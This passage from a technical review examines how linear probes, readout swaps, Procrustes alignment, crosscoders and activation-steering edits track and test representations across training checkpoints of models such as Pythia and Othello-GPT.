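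For next-token prediction, the readout did lag behind the activations. He and colleagues took activations of the one-billion-parameter Pythia on Wikipedia text in nine languages and measured the loss under readouts from other checkpoints. The step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) on step-256 activations and by 0.15 nats on step-512 activations. These reductions multiply the typical probability of the right token by about 4.5 and 1.16, respectively.

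But only 2.3% of the tokens in this test were English, although Pythia trained mostly on English. On English, the best readouts gained just 0.048 and 0.064 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised the loss on step-256 activations by 0.726. The large average gain therefore comes mainly from languages that were rare in training.

An experiment on four models with 31 million parameters provides causal evidence about the readout's timing. Three models differed only in how fast the readout learned, which was a quarter, one or four times the normal rate. Early in training, a slower readout led to a larger gap between a probe's predictions of how common the next token would be and the model's own. The gap closed by step 1,024 in every run except the one with the slowest readout, where it took until step 2,048. The models ended with nearly the same loss. Each setting had only one run. The effect may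 be smaller in larger models, because the readout held 42% of these models' parameters but holds only about 10% of Pythia-1B's.

Readout swaps have a weakness that refitted probes don't. The model's final normalisation multiplies each coordinate of the activations by a learned number. If training doubled one of these numbers and halved the matching column of the readout, the outputs would stay the same, but a swap would pair the doubled coordinate with a column from another checkpoint and give a different answer. He and colleagues point out that this rescaling doesn't affect a probe on standardised activations.

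### Rotating one checkpoint onto another

Alignment offers a compromise between a fixed and a fresh probe. The researcher runs the same inputs through checkpoints $s$ and $t$, centres both sets of activations, and looks for the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that minimises

$$\sum_x\lVert R\,h_t(x)-h_s(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{with }R^\top R=I$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its solution comes from the singular value decomposition

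$$\sum_x h_s(x)\,h_t(x)^\top=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad R=UV^\top$$

The probe from checkpoint $s$ then takes $R\,h_t$ as input. This restores the probe's full accuracy without any labels if the activations have only rotated, but no rotation can restore it if the activations no longer encode the label.

If the researcher replaces the rotation with an arbitrary matrix $A$ fitted by least squares, the alignment amounts to training a fresh probe with the old probe's scores as labels. Applying the old probe to $A\,h_t$ means using the weights $A^\top w$ on $h_t$. Least squares treats each output separately, so these are the same weights one would get by fitting a new linear model to predict the old probe's scores from $h_t$. The aligned probe therefore has the fresh probe's problems, including success on an untrained network.

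A rotation has about half as many free parameters as a general linear map and must preserve all lengths and angles, so it can't be tailored to one label. But a rotation in 512 dimensions still has 130,816 free parameters, so one fitted on few inputs could match them by accident. The inputs used to fit the rotation should therefore be different from those used to score the probe.

Duan tested label-free alignment on 216 of the updated probes. Alignment repaired all 111 that had lost enough accuracy to need it. The criterion was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its loss or reached an AUC above 0.70, but the actual recoveries were much better. For personal information, the old probes' AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and alignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs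 of inputs made the probes worse, so the success depended on matching the right activations.

Aligning the final readout to an earlier checkpoint can also reduce its accuracy. At step 1,000, the one-billion-parameter Pythia got 80.0% of the simple agreement prompts right with its own readout and 92.5% with the final readout on the same activations. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible over the whole vocabulary, accuracy fell to 56.6%. Matching only the overall scale left it at 92.5%.

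He and colleagues conclude that the final readout's advantage depends on its coordinate frame. The advantage could still be real, because both checkpoints belong to one training run and their coordinates may well have kept some of their meaning. The rotation also had to fit every token in the vocabulary, so it can fit the few verb forms in the task poorly. The low score after alignment is good evidence that the two readouts differ by more than a rotation, at least for these verbs. On next-token loss, by contrast, the same intermediate readouts remained best for the step-256 and step-512 activations after alignment.

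Comparisons between alignment methods also depend on the probe. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Procrustes alignment gave better calibration than the alternative in six of seven model pairs at one penalty setting, but in only two of seven with probes selected another way.

### Angles between fresh probes

A researcher who has already fitted fresh probes can compare their weights directly. For two yes-no probes, this is the angle between two vectors. A probe with several classes has several weight vectors, which span a subspace. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used principal angles to compare such subspaces. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the angles are

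$$\theta_i=\arccos\sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that a direction in one is perpendicular to everything in the other.

Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, when BERT's probe scores rose most steeply, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. They were still turning by 5° to 20° per checkpoint at the end of training, long after the scores had almost levelled off. By the formula for a single direction, a 20° turn would lower a fixed probe's accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.0%, so measuring angles can reveal movement that a fixed probe would miss. The angles can't be added up to get the total turn, because successive turns may cancel.

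The angles exceeded 80° for models trained from different random starting weights, and were about 60° for copies with the same starting weights but slightly different training text. Some of the directions therefore seem to come from the starting weights, and a probe fitted on one training run can't be expected to work on another.

Part of the angle between probes from different checkpoints may come from fitting the probe rather than from a change in the network. When several directions predict the label about equally well, small changes in the data can change the weights a lot while barely changing the predictions. The angle between two probes fitted to separate halves of the data at one checkpoint measures this effect. The probes of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also use a weighted mixture of all layers and relearn the mixture each time, so an angle can grow because the probe weights the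 layers differently. An angle shows that the best probe changed, but not necessarily that the network changed where it represents the label.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A shared dictionary tries to follow many pieces of information at once without choosing labels first. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder, a small network that rebuilds the activations of several checkpoints from one list of features. Each feature has a strength for every token of text, and only a few are above zero at a time. If $x_c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$, then

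$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c+b\Bigr),\qquad \hat x_c=W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_c$$

Training makes each $\hat x_c$ close to $x_c$ while penalising the use of many features. The strengths $f$ are common to all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own directions in $W^c_{\text{dec}}$. A feature can thus keep its identity while its direction turns. For two checkpoints, the share

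$$\frac{\lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}{\lVert W^{c_1}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert+\lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}$$

is close to 0 if feature $i$ matters mainly for rebuilding the first checkpoint, close to 1 if it matters mainly for the second, and one half if it matters equally for both.

Bayazit and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on the middle layer of three language models. For Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, and estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb form. A feature that responded to the word fragment "-ans" contributed mostly at the first checkpoint. A feature for plural nouns that describe people had almost no effect at the first checkpoint and its largest effect at the second. A feature for prepositions mattered almost only at the last checkpoint, although the model's accuracy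 on the task had been stable since the second. The accuracy of a fresh probe for grammatical number could have stayed the same throughout these changes.

He and colleagues describe a related crosscoder by Ge and colleagues, and adapted it to the rows of the readout. It adds a gate that lets a feature be active at some checkpoints and off at others. If $z_i$ is the shared strength and $D_i^{(t)}$ is the feature's direction at checkpoint $t$, the feature is active there only when

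$$z_i\,\lVert D_i^{(t)}\rVert>\theta_i$$

for a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Without the norm in this condition, the feature would be active for a given token at every checkpoint or at none.

Sharing the strengths across checkpoints can make a feature seem present early in training when the network holds only part of it. The encoder adds up contributions from all checkpoints, so the strength of a "D3 is mine" feature could come entirely from the final checkpoint's activations. The early checkpoint's decoder would then use that feature to reconstruct anything correlated with it, such as whether someone has played on D3, which even an untrained network preserves. Including an untrained checkpoint in the dictionary would show how large this effect is.

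A dictionary may also lack a feature for some squares of a board. Bayazit and colleagues warn that early features are harder to interpret and that the choice of checkpoints affects the conclusions. Matching features to the world state afterwards still requires labels.

### A concept defined by one checkpoint

A fixed probe tests whether the network represents the board at other checkpoints the same way it does at the checkpoint where the probe was trained. If an early network represents the board in layer 4 and the final network represents it in layer 6, a probe trained on layer 6 of the final network will miss the early board. It will also miss a board represented in layer 6 along different directions. A low score on the backward curve is therefore evidence that the earlier network lacked the final form of the representation, but it gives little evidence about whether that network represented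 the board at all.

The forward design has the opposite bias. An early probe learns whatever predicts the labels at that point, which may be a shortcut. In the study of moral sentences, an early probe might rely on the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. If the network later separated moral meaning from pleasantness, the probe's accuracy would fall, and the network would appear to have lost a distinction it had refined.

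Using the last checkpoint as the standard also means that the date assigned to an early event can depend on what happens afterwards. In the invented four-checkpoint table, the final probe scores 97.0% at step 4,000, so with a threshold of 90% the backward onset is step 4,000. Suppose that training continues and the direction turns by a further 60°. A probe fitted at the new end would score 63.6% at step 4,000 and 84.1% at step 64,000, so its onset would come after step 64,000, even though the network at step 4,000 is the same. Repeating the backward curve with several reference checkpoints exposes this dependence. If the curves agree on an onset, it doesn't depend on where training stopped.

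## When does the network begin to use what the probe reads?

Neither a fresh nor a fixed probe can show that the network uses the board state, because both only read the activations. In a causal check, the researcher edits the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the predicted moves suit the new board.

Suppose black is about to move, with a black disc on C3, white discs on D3 and E3, and nothing on F3. Black may play F3 because this traps the two white discs. If the disc on E3 were black, F3 would trap nothing in this row. So if the network uses the board state the probe reads, changing E3 from "theirs" to "mine" in the activations should make F3 less likely, unless another line also makes it legal. If the researcher removes the disc from E3 instead, E3 becomes a legal move, since a black disc there would trap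 D3. Players never use the same square twice in the training games, so the network can't have memorised such a move.

Li et al. and Nanda et al. scored edits of this kind on 1,000 positions. If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. These two counts are equal, so every wrong move adds two errors. Without any edit, the network averaged 2.72 errors per board, or about 1.4 wrong moves. When Nanda et al. added the linear probe's directions to change a disc's colour, the average fell to 0.10, or one wrong move in 20 boards. When they removed discs instead, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

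### Erasing, steering and swapping

Let $\hat w$ be a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, so that $\hat w\cdot h$ is the part of the activation that the probe reads. Three common edits all have the form

$$h'=h+(c-\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w$$

and differ only in $c$, the value that this part has afterwards.

Erasing sets $c$ to zero or, better, to its average over the data, so that $c$ no longer varies with the board. If the network's predictions get worse, the network relied on something along that direction. To erase several directions at once, the researcher collects them as perpendicular unit columns of a matrix $U$ and computes $h'=h-UU^\top h$.

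Steering sets $c=\hat w\cdot h+\lambda$, which moves the activation a distance $\lambda$ towards one label. Nanda and colleagues steered this way at every layer. Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, which has no single direction to steer along, so they changed the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the board they wanted.

Swapping replaces $c$ with its value from another input, such as a game in which the disc on E3 really is black, so the new value lies within the range that the network normally produces. In activation patching, researchers swap whole activations between two runs to find the layer at which the output starts to follow the second input.

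### Repeating the edit at every checkpoint

To date the start of use, the researcher fits a probe at each checkpoint, makes the edit and records its effect $e$ on the output. Some effect is likely whatever the direction, because any disturbance can change the predictions, and a network's sensitivity to disturbance may itself change during training. A matched null measures this. The researcher repeats the edit along many random directions, with the same length and at the same place, and computes

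$$z=\frac{e-\mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{null}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random edits' effects. The baseline of 2.72 errors in Othello is not a null of this kind, since it comes from making no edit. That matters less there, because a random push is unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of one particular board.

The error count works badly early in training. An untrained Othello-GPT's top prediction is illegal 93% of the time, so a failed edit at that stage would say nothing about the board. A graded effect is more informative. Let $L$ be the legal moves on the true board, $L'$ those on the edited board, and $\Delta_m$ the change in the network's score for move $m$ after the edit. Then

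$$e=\operatorname*{mean}_{m\in L'\setminus L}\Delta_m-\operatorname*{mean}_{m\in L\setminus L'}\Delta_m$$

is positive when the edit favours moves that only the new board allows over moves that only the old one allows. (An edit has to add at least one legal move and remove at least one to count.) This measure could rise well before the network's top predictions are reliably legal.

No study of Othello, chess or maze networks appears to have repeated its activation edits across training checkpoints. Jin and Rinard followed their Karel network through training, but they changed the meanings of the instructions rather than the activations, which tests the probe more than the network. The evidence across checkpoints comes from language models.

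### Steering at 48 points in Pythia's training

Xun studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. The four families of tasks differed in how the model had to choose an answer, for example despite distracting cues or against a habit learned in training. For every combination of model, checkpoint and task, Xun fitted a logistic probe, scaled its direction to length 1, added it to the activations, and measured the change in the margin between the scores of the correct token and the highest-scoring other token.

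The probes' AUC was at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards, but steering had almost no effect. Of the 48 values of $z$ in the table, one for each model and step, 43 lie between $-2$ and $2$.

| Step | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | −2.68 | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | −2.65 | −0.57 | −2.48 | −0.55 | −2.43 |
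| 4,000 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | −0.95 | 0.25 | 1.21 | −0.91 | 0.80 | 2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 1.38 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | −0.60 | 1.22 | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

Only five of the 48 values fall outside the range. If steering never had any effect and the null were normal, about two would fall outside by chance, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time. But all 12 values at the first two checkpoints are negative, averaging −1.4, whereas the other 36 average 0.3. Early in training, pushing the activations towards the answer seems to have made the answer slightly less likely.

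The one clearly positive value, for the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, is probably noise. No average effect in the grid exceeded 0.016, while a typical random edit moved the score of a model that size by 0.033. Xun makes no claim about timing from this value.

Xun concludes that representations become readable long before they become causal. But the relative strength of an edit of length 1 changes during training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction was 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end, so the same edit was 26 times the usual size at first and less than half of it later. The early harm could come from pushing activations far outside their normal range, and the later lack of effect could come from an edit that was too small. Xun reports evidence against the second explanation: wherever the result was null, the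 effect stayed flat over a range of edit strengths.

Xun also divides the effect by the typical size of the activations along the direction, gets at most 0.11% for the three largest models at the end of training, and infers that the network makes less and less use of what it writes there. But this divides a change in output score by a length in activation space, so the result isn't a proportion, and larger activations alone make it smaller.

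The late null results are also poor evidence that the model doesn't use the label. At the final checkpoint of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the model's own answer scores separated the two labels with an AUC of 0.968, up from 0.534 at step 1,000, so some path from the prompt to the output must carry the label by then. Steering still gave $z=-0.56$, so the edit evidently missed that path. Since the method failed to detect use that almost certainly exists, its null results at earlier checkpoints are weak evidence that use had not begun.

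Xun fitted a new probe for each combination of model, checkpoint and task, then froze it. These "frozen" probes are therefore fresh probes, and the grid can't show whether one direction gains influence as training proceeds. The grid also has no untrained checkpoint. The tasks are narrow contrasts between answer formats, which a probe might read from the wording of the prompt. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 units of one pattern, but that pattern includes only units whose milestones occur in the expected order, so the count adds little. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models pointed the same way with smaller differences, and it counts as weak under Xun's preset rule.

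### Repairing wrong answers

Ravulapalli and Chadha got a very different result in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. The prompts again ask for the task paired with one entity, with six pairs in each prompt and 25 possible tasks. When the probe disagrees with the model's answer, the edit pushes the activation from the model's answer towards the probe's:

$$h'=h+0.5\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{w_{\text{probe}}-w_{\text{answer}}}{\lVert w_{\text{probe}}-w_{\text{answer}}\rVert}$$

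Over seven checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the share of wrong answers that this edit repaired rose from 1.9% to 66.8%. An edit of the same length in a wrong direction repaired 7.7% at the final checkpoint. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the share that the first edit repaired rose from 15.8% to 51.1%.

Counting only the wrong answers that the edit corrects overstates how well the method works, because the edit can also make right answers wrong. Over all trials at step 8,000, the edit lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

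It's tempting to conclude that the network came to rely on the direction during training. But the edit aims at whatever the probe predicts, so a better probe also produces more repairs. To look into this, Ravulapalli and Chadha compared three edits of equal length on the same wrong answers. One aimed at the correct task, one at the probe's choice and one in a random direction. The table gives the share repaired. (These rates come from saved counts that differ somewhat from the headline figures.)

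| Model | Step | Wrong answers | Correct target | Probe's target | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 80.2% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| 1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 88.9% | 64.2% | 7.7% |
| 6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 45.8% | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| 6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 87.4% | 54.9% | 8.2% |

In the smaller model, edits towards the correct task already worked at step 8,000, so most of the later rise in probe-guided repair probably comes from the probe picking the correct task more often. A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that edits towards a wrong task never repair an answer, and that edits towards the correct task work equally well whether or not the probe would have identified it. Under these assumptions, the probe-guided repair rate divided by the repair rate for edits towards the correct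 task gives the share of wrong answers on which the probe is right. This estimate is 23% at step 8,000 and 72% at the end. In a separate set of trials, the probe was right on 23% of the model's errors at step 8,000 and 83% at the end.

Better targets can't explain the rise in repairs before step 8,000. In those separate trials, the probe was right on 23% of errors at both step 1,000 and step 8,000, yet repairs with the correct target rose from 3% to 80%. Either the network began to respond to the edit, or the edit improved, which could happen because its direction comes from the probe's weights and the layer changed between checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't separate these explanations because their saved files omit which target the probe chose on each trial. In the larger model, repairs with the correct target kept rising to the end of training, so better targets explain less there.

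### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia at the same steps, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

| | Xun | Ravulapalli and Chadha |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Contrasts between answer formats | Recalling which task belongs to an entity |
| Length of edit | 1 | Half the length of the activation |
| Effect measured | Average change in the answer's margin | Share of wrong answers repaired |
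| 6.9B at step 8,000 | $z=0.80$ | 46% with correct target, 3% at random |
| 6.9B at step 143,000 | $z=0.45$ | 87% with correct target, 8% at random |

If an activation vector had length 100, the second study's edit would be 50 times as long as the first's. This difference would not affect $z$ if the output responded in proportion to the edit, because longer random edits would have larger effects too. Length matters when the response has a threshold, as a choice between words does. On a set of held-out errors by the 1.4-billion-parameter model at the end of training, the word the model chose scored a median of 1.6 higher than the correct one. That gap is a hundred times the largest average change in Xun's grid, so edits that small could hardly have corrected a typical error.

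The labels also differ. In the entity task, the label is the word the model should output next, and the probe reads the position where the model predicts that word. A push towards the label "paint" may simply make the model output "paint", whether or not it retrieved who was meant to paint. An Othello edit is a harder test because the square that changes is usually not the square of the predicted move. In the opening example, the edit to E3 can affect F3 only through the rules of the game. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that their repairs don't show that the unedited model uses the same direction.

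### Right answers in the activations before the output

The same paper describes a second implementation, which shares no analysis code with the first and uses a single layer across every public checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972 while the model's own accuracy reached 0.610, and the gap between them widened during training. But the two accuracies didn't start to rise at detectably different times. The estimated lag was 0.061 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which puts one onset at 1.15 times the training step of the other, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.63. The probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so it is still unclear which accuracy began to rise first.

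Billa reports a clearer lead for the probe on arithmetic and sorting, measured at the last checkpoint before each network got half of its answers right. Part of that lead arises because the network had to produce a whole correct answer, while the probe was scored on each character. In the parity task, the answer is "ODD" or "EVEN", spelled out letter by letter. A probe that predicts the first letter at chance and infers the rest from the letters already given gets half a letter wrong per word on average. The words average 3.5 letters, so its accuracy is 86%. Billa's probes scored between 87% and 94% on this task, while the networks scored between 42% and 49%.

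For adding two-digit numbers, the smallest network got 43% of answers right, and its probe got 75% of characters right. If the probe's errors were independent, it would get 56% of two-digit sums and 42% of three-digit sums fully right, which leaves little of the gap between probe and network. A large gap remains for sorting. The smallest network sorted 34% of lists of five numbers correctly, and its probe got 98% of characters right. Under the same assumption, the probe would get about 83% of whole lists right, even if an answer takes nine characters, counting spaces.

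This kind of lead shows that a probe can recover information the output doesn't yet express, as He and colleagues also found with verb forms. It doesn't show when the network begins to use that information, because Billa never edited the probed directions. The network might use the information in some of its computation while its final answers are still wrong, or it might later reach the right answers without relying on those directions.

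### Why an edit can fail although the network uses the information

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". The strings used 20 or more types of bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open.

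Linear probes could partly recover how many brackets were open (the depth) and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Erasing the directions the probes read hardly affected the networks' accuracy. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention to the matching open bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points. They ran these interventions only on trained networks, but they tracked the probe's score throughout training. The score for depth and the network's accuracy levelled off together by step 5,000. A fresh-probe curve would therefore make depth look like something the network had learned in order to do the task.

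The erasure results are less clear than the attention result, as the drops in accuracy for distance show.

| Directions erased (of 64) | Probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |

Erasing random directions did far more damage than erasing the probe's directions. This control matches the number of directions erased but not the size of the change to the activation $h$, which is $\lVert UU^\top h\rVert$. If the activations vary little along the probe's directions, erasing them is a much smaller edit than erasing random ones. A fairer comparison would scale the random edits to the same length as the probe's.

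The effect of erasing information also depends on where it is erased. The probes read the output of the final layer, after all attention has finished. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine the second layer's attention, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with only eight dimensions removed. The network may therefore use this information before the final layer's output, where erasing it had no effect. Confirming this would require a comparison with random removals of the same size, because removing eight random dimensions might also disrupt attention.

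A network can also store several copies of a fact. Suppose a move's score depends on $a\,m_1+b\,m_2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are two copies of whether a disc is mine (+1) or theirs (−1). Changing only the first copy from −1 to +1 changes the sum from $-(a+b)$ to $a-b$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the sum stays negative and the predicted move may not change, even though the network uses both copies.

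Othello-GPT seems to have this property. Li and colleagues edited every layer from a chosen one onwards because later layers otherwise bring back information from before the edit, but they changed only the activations at the latest move. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that the activations at earlier moves still hold the true board, and that information leaks into later layers and makes the edit less effective.

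An edit can also be made at too late a layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that edits at the last few layers of an Othello network could fail to change its decision, although linear probes are near their peak accuracy there. The board may remain readable after the network has stopped using it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. But editing every layer worked even near the end of the game, with 0.112 errors per board, so the network was still using the board then.

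Networks trained on the same task may do the lookup in different layers. One of Sharma and colleagues' networks looked up the open bracket in its first layer instead of its second. In a related grammar task, blocking one connection in the second layer reduced three of four networks to guessing, while the fourth failed only when both layers were blocked. If the lookup moves from one layer to another during training, and only the later layer is edited at each checkpoint, use would appear to start when the lookup moved.

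A probe's direction can be the best one for reading a label but the wrong one for steering the network. Suppose two activations are $h_1=y+n$ and $h_2=n$, where $y$ is the label and $n$ is shared noise. A probe with weights $(1,-1)$ recovers $y$ exactly. Now suppose a later neuron computes $h_1+h_2=y+2n$, a noisy version of the label. Steering along $(1,-1)$ adds as much to $h_1$ as it takes from $h_2$, so the sum doesn't change and the edit fails, even though the neuron responds to the label.

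Steering along the difference between the two classes' average activations avoids this problem. If $r$ is any set of weights that a later component applies to the activations, then

$$E[r\cdot h\mid y=1]-E[r\cdot h\mid y=-1]=r\cdot(\bar h_{1}-\bar h_{-1})$$

so a push along $\bar h_1-\bar h_{-1}$ changes the input of every component whose average input depends on the label. In the example this direction is $(1,0)$. Trying both directions at each checkpoint would show whether a null comes from the choice of direction.

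### Why an edit can succeed although the network ignores the information

A large edit can push the activations outside the range they take on real inputs. Suppose that a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat w\cdot h-5)$ and that $\hat w\cdot h$ never exceeds 3 on real inputs. The neuron always outputs zero, so the network doesn't use it. If the researcher pushes $\hat w\cdot h$ to 10, the neuron becomes active and may change the output. Random edits of the same length would not reproduce this effect, because it is specific to the direction $\hat w$.

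Swapping keeps the edited part within its normal range, but the combination may still be unnatural, such as when one disc comes from a different game. Matching the edit's length to the typical difference between classes at each checkpoint would at least prevent the drift in relative length that affects Xun's grid. Plotting the effect against the edit's length also helps, because an effect that appears only beyond the normal range is poor evidence that the network uses what the probe reads.

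A successful edit also doesn't identify the network's own direction precisely. *MetaOthello* trained networks on pairs of game variants and steered the board of one game with probes fitted to the other. This worked nearly as well as using the game's own probes, even where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. The paper applied the edits at every layer, which it says may push harder than necessary. Steering along a direction 60° away from the right one still gives half the push, and doubling the edit's length makes up for the loss. A fixed probe could therefore still steer the network after the probe had become less accurate at reading it.

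A successful swap is the weakest evidence when the researcher trains the edit itself. Sutter and colleagues searched for reversible maps that make swaps succeed, and in the language-model experiment already described, deep maps worked on an untrained network. They found the same with a three-layer network that received two pairs of vectors. It had to answer "true" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they were equal in only one. With random weights, the network could not do this task, but the most complex maps still made its output follow the swapped equalities more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the trained network, linear maps worked much better at the first layer than at the third, which suggested where the computation took place. More powerful, nonlinear maps removed this difference and worked almost perfectly at every layer.

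Their proof shows how this can happen. It assumes, among other things, that every input has its own activation vector and that every possible output has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then sort the activations by any property of the input, even one that the network never computed. The map computes the property itself, much as a powerful probe can replay a game from the moves. After the swap, it can return whichever activation gives the output expected under the hypothesis. The proof also assumes that the network solves the task, but in the experiments nonlinear maps aligned even Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the name task.

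Researchers need to compare a trained map with maps of the same kind trained on an untrained copy of the network and tested on new inputs. Random directions are the wrong baseline because, unlike the map, they weren't trained to pass the test. If the maps from the untrained copy pass, the method can't show that the network began using the information at any later checkpoint.

Edits that use a probe's direction are safer in this respect. The probe learns from board labels, not from the network's moves, so its training can't select a direction for its effect on those moves. Choosing the edit's layer or length by how well it changes the moves brings back some of the problem, so that choice needs a separate set of games.
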